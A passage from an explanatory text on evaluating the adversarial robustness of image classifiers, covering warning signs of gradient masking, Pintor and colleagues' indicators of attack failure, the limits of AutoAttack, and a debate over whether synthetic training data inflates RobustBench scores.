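Extra data added 5.9 points to the smaller network and 8.7 to the larger one. Without extra data, the larger network was only 0.3 points ahead.

Weight averaging and early stopping can distort a comparison in the same way if only one method benefits from them, as the FastAT and TRADES results showed.

The test attacks must also match. Carlini criticises papers that compare a new defence's accuracy under standard attacks with an older defence's accuracy under attacks designed to break it. In 2018 he considered this the most common comparison in the literature.

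### Warning signs in a table of results

Some errors are visible in the published figures, because certain attacks should never do better than others. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it is probably stuck or its steps are too large.
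- **Transferred attacks beat direct ones.** An attacker with the network's weights can do everything that an attacker without them can. If the weights don't help, the gradients are probably misleading.
- **Accuracy does not reach zero with an unlimited budget.** The attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any survivors show that the search failed.
- **Random search succeeds where gradients fail.** Random changes rarely fool a network, so a gradient attack should find these errors first.
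- **A larger budget does not cause more errors.** Every smaller change is still available, so the attack should do at least as well, and a much larger budget should cause many more errors.

The following invented results are for a network whose designer claims 60% robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 61% |
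| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 60% |
| PGD images made on another network | 8/255 | 47% |
| Random search, 100,000 tries per image | 8/255 | 58% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 32/255 | 59% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 255/255 | 31% |

All five signs are present. FGSM caused errors on at least 8% of the images that the model still classified correctly under 100-step PGD. The transferred attack did so on at least 13% of those images and random search on at least 2%. Quadrupling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy by one point, and 31% of the images were still classified correctly when the attack could change them without limit.

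Robust accuracy is therefore at most 47%, not the claimed 60%, and it is lower if the attacks fooled the network on different images. A convergence test would not catch this error, because an attack can converge to a poor solution. Here, ten times as many steps lowered accuracy by only one point.

Carlini suggests plotting the loss at each step for a single image. If the attack is not making steady progress, a smaller step may help. He also recommends examining the images on which only the weaker attack succeeded, to find out what they have in common.

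These signs were common in practice. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference relied on unusable gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training, one of the two that did not rely on them, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five signs. But Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not reveal every case, so their absence is weaker evidence than their presence.

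Researchers sometimes explain away warning signs, such as iterative attacks failing to beat one-step attacks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which reports that fixing one line of code breaks a defence called Sabre, reproduces its designers' replies to such checks. They argued that iterative attacks would beat one-step attacks if applied only to images that the network initially classified correctly. This argument points to a flaw in how errors were counted. If an initially misclassified image always counts as an error, an attack can't raise the reported accuracy by accidentally correcting it.

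The designers also excluded random noise and gradient-free attacks because their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may change, but Carlini argues that it must not restrict how the attacker searches. An attacker with access to the gradients can also add random noise.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* offers automatic checks that look inside a single attack instead of comparing several.

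| Indicator | What it detects | When it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | A step with no derivative, or a numerical breakdown | The input gradient is zero or its computation fails |
| Unstable predictions | A random or very uneven loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the image |
| Silent success | An attack that discards its own success | The final image does not fool the network, but an earlier one did |
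| Incomplete optimisation | An attack that stopped too soon | The last ten steps supplied 1% or more of the total improvement in the best loss |
| Transfer failure | An attack on a poor substitute for the defended network | The image fools the substitute but not the defended network |
| Unconstrained attack failure | A search stuck in a flat or misleading region | The attack fails even without a budget |

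The second indicator averages the relative changes in the loss:

V = average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, capped at 1

Here L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ is the loss at the i-th nearby point. If L₀ is 0.50 and four nearby points have losses of 0.44, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.62, the relative changes are 12%, 16%, 0% and 24%. Their average is 13%, so the indicator would trigger. A gradient computed at one of these points gives little information about the others.

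Pintor and colleagues check the first two indicators on ten images before the attack, because attacking the whole test set with useless gradients is pointless. They then run the attack, check the next three indicators on every image, and test the unconstrained attack on ten images. Each indicator has a matching fix.

When the loss is unstable, the repaired attack averages it over many randomly perturbed copies of the image so that the gradient reflects the general slope. For a step without a derivative, such as JPEG compression, the attack uses the real step to compute the prediction and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Compression barely changes an image, so the approximation can return the image unchanged.

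The table shows robust accuracy for three defences. The middle columns show Auto-PGD results with two different losses. For JPEG compression, Auto-PGD ran on the undefended network, and the resulting adversarial images were then transferred to the defended one.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
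| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

The original attack on k-winners-take-all triggered four indicators: unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation and unconstrained failure. The attack on random transformations triggered the first three, and the attack on JPEG compression triggered transfer failure. Across these three defences and the four whose faulty attacks the previous section described, the repairs lowered robust accuracy by between 32 and 94 percentage points.

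Each figure is based on 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drops are much larger than that. The indicators also did not trigger on two sound evaluations, one of an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%, which suggests that they do not trigger on every evaluation.

A model may not be robust even when an attack triggers no indicators of failure, since a better attack may exist. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two indicators, so the defense's 9% robust accuracy may be too high.

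### Where AutoAttack falls short

AutoAttack removes many of these choices, but a defence can defeat a fixed attack without being more robust. Carlini compares this to a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the old method of decoding fails, but the cipher is no more secure. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks to RobustBench, especially for entries that AutoAttack flags as doubtful.

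The gap between the results of Auto-PGD and the repaired attacks on k-winners-take-all and JPEG compression shows how much adapting an attack can matter. The full AutoAttack would do better than either version of Auto-PGD alone, but it still cannot adapt to a new defence.

Attacking with the DLR loss can inflate the reported robustness of defences that reject suspicious images. On the detector by Yu and colleagues, the DLR version of the attack left 68% accuracy and the cross-entropy version left 3%. On deep neural rejection, the figures were 20% and 2%. Pintor and colleagues found that deep neural rejection often gave nearly equal scores to all classes. The DLR loss divides by a difference between scores, so it stops working when that difference is close to zero.

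AutoAttack also returns the clean image when it finds no adversarial example. This doesn't affect the measured robustness of the attacked network, but if the researcher then tests a second network on the same images, some of them are unmodified, and the second network looks more robust than it is.

Inflated robustness is mainly a danger with unusual defences and collapsed networks. The evidence for ordinary adversarially trained networks is more reassuring. Pan found that AutoAttack and 20-step PGD with five restarts ranked individual images by difficulty almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On his own networks, AutoAttack's other two components found almost no errors that its two Auto-PGD components had missed.

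An AutoAttack score also applies only to the perturbation budget used in the test. When Xia and colleagues added attacks that limit the sum of all the changes instead of the largest one, the worst-case accuracy of their PGD-trained network fell from 56.5% to 3.5%. The first figure was correct for its budget, but it would overstate the network's robustness to small changes in general.

### Does synthetic training data inflate leaderboard scores?

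The top RobustBench entries train on very large numbers of generated images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that some of these images are so similar to test images that the network effectively trains on near-duplicates of the test set. They report three findings:

1. The synthetic images resemble the test set more closely than the original training images do.
2. The test images that benefit most from synthetic data are those with the most similar synthetic images.
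3. Training on a small fraction of the synthetic images, such as the most similar 1%, can give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

The third finding doesn't establish that the leaderboard scores are inflated. If the researchers selected images by their similarity to the test set, they used information about the test set that the leaderboard entrants did not have. The experiment would then show which synthetic images are useful for this test, not that the full dataset gives an unfair advantage.

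A less troubling explanation for the similarity is that a good image generator produces pictures from roughly the same distribution as the test set, so almost any new CIFAR-10 image will resemble some of the hundreds of millions it generates. If so, the network's robustness would carry over to new images of the same kind, although perhaps not to photographs from other sources.

Earlier evidence fits this explanation. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) sorted 6 million synthetic images into ten groups by how closely they resembled real data, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training set. Robust test accuracy differed by up to 4 points between groups and was highest for the group closest to the real data. The paper measured closeness to real images in general, not to particular test images, so realism alone can make synthetic data more useful.

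A fresh test set would help decide between the two accounts. If networks trained on synthetic data lost much more robust accuracy on new images than other networks, their original scores were probably helped by synthetic images that happened to resemble the old test images. If all the networks lost about the same amount, the claim of inflation would be hard to defend.

The claim seems to have no published reply. The FastAT paper and Pan's study of weight drift both cite it with approval, but Pan is the first author of all three papers, so their support is not independent. The concern is still a good reason to compare training methods without extra data, as FastAT does, because that comparison is fair whichever explanation is right.
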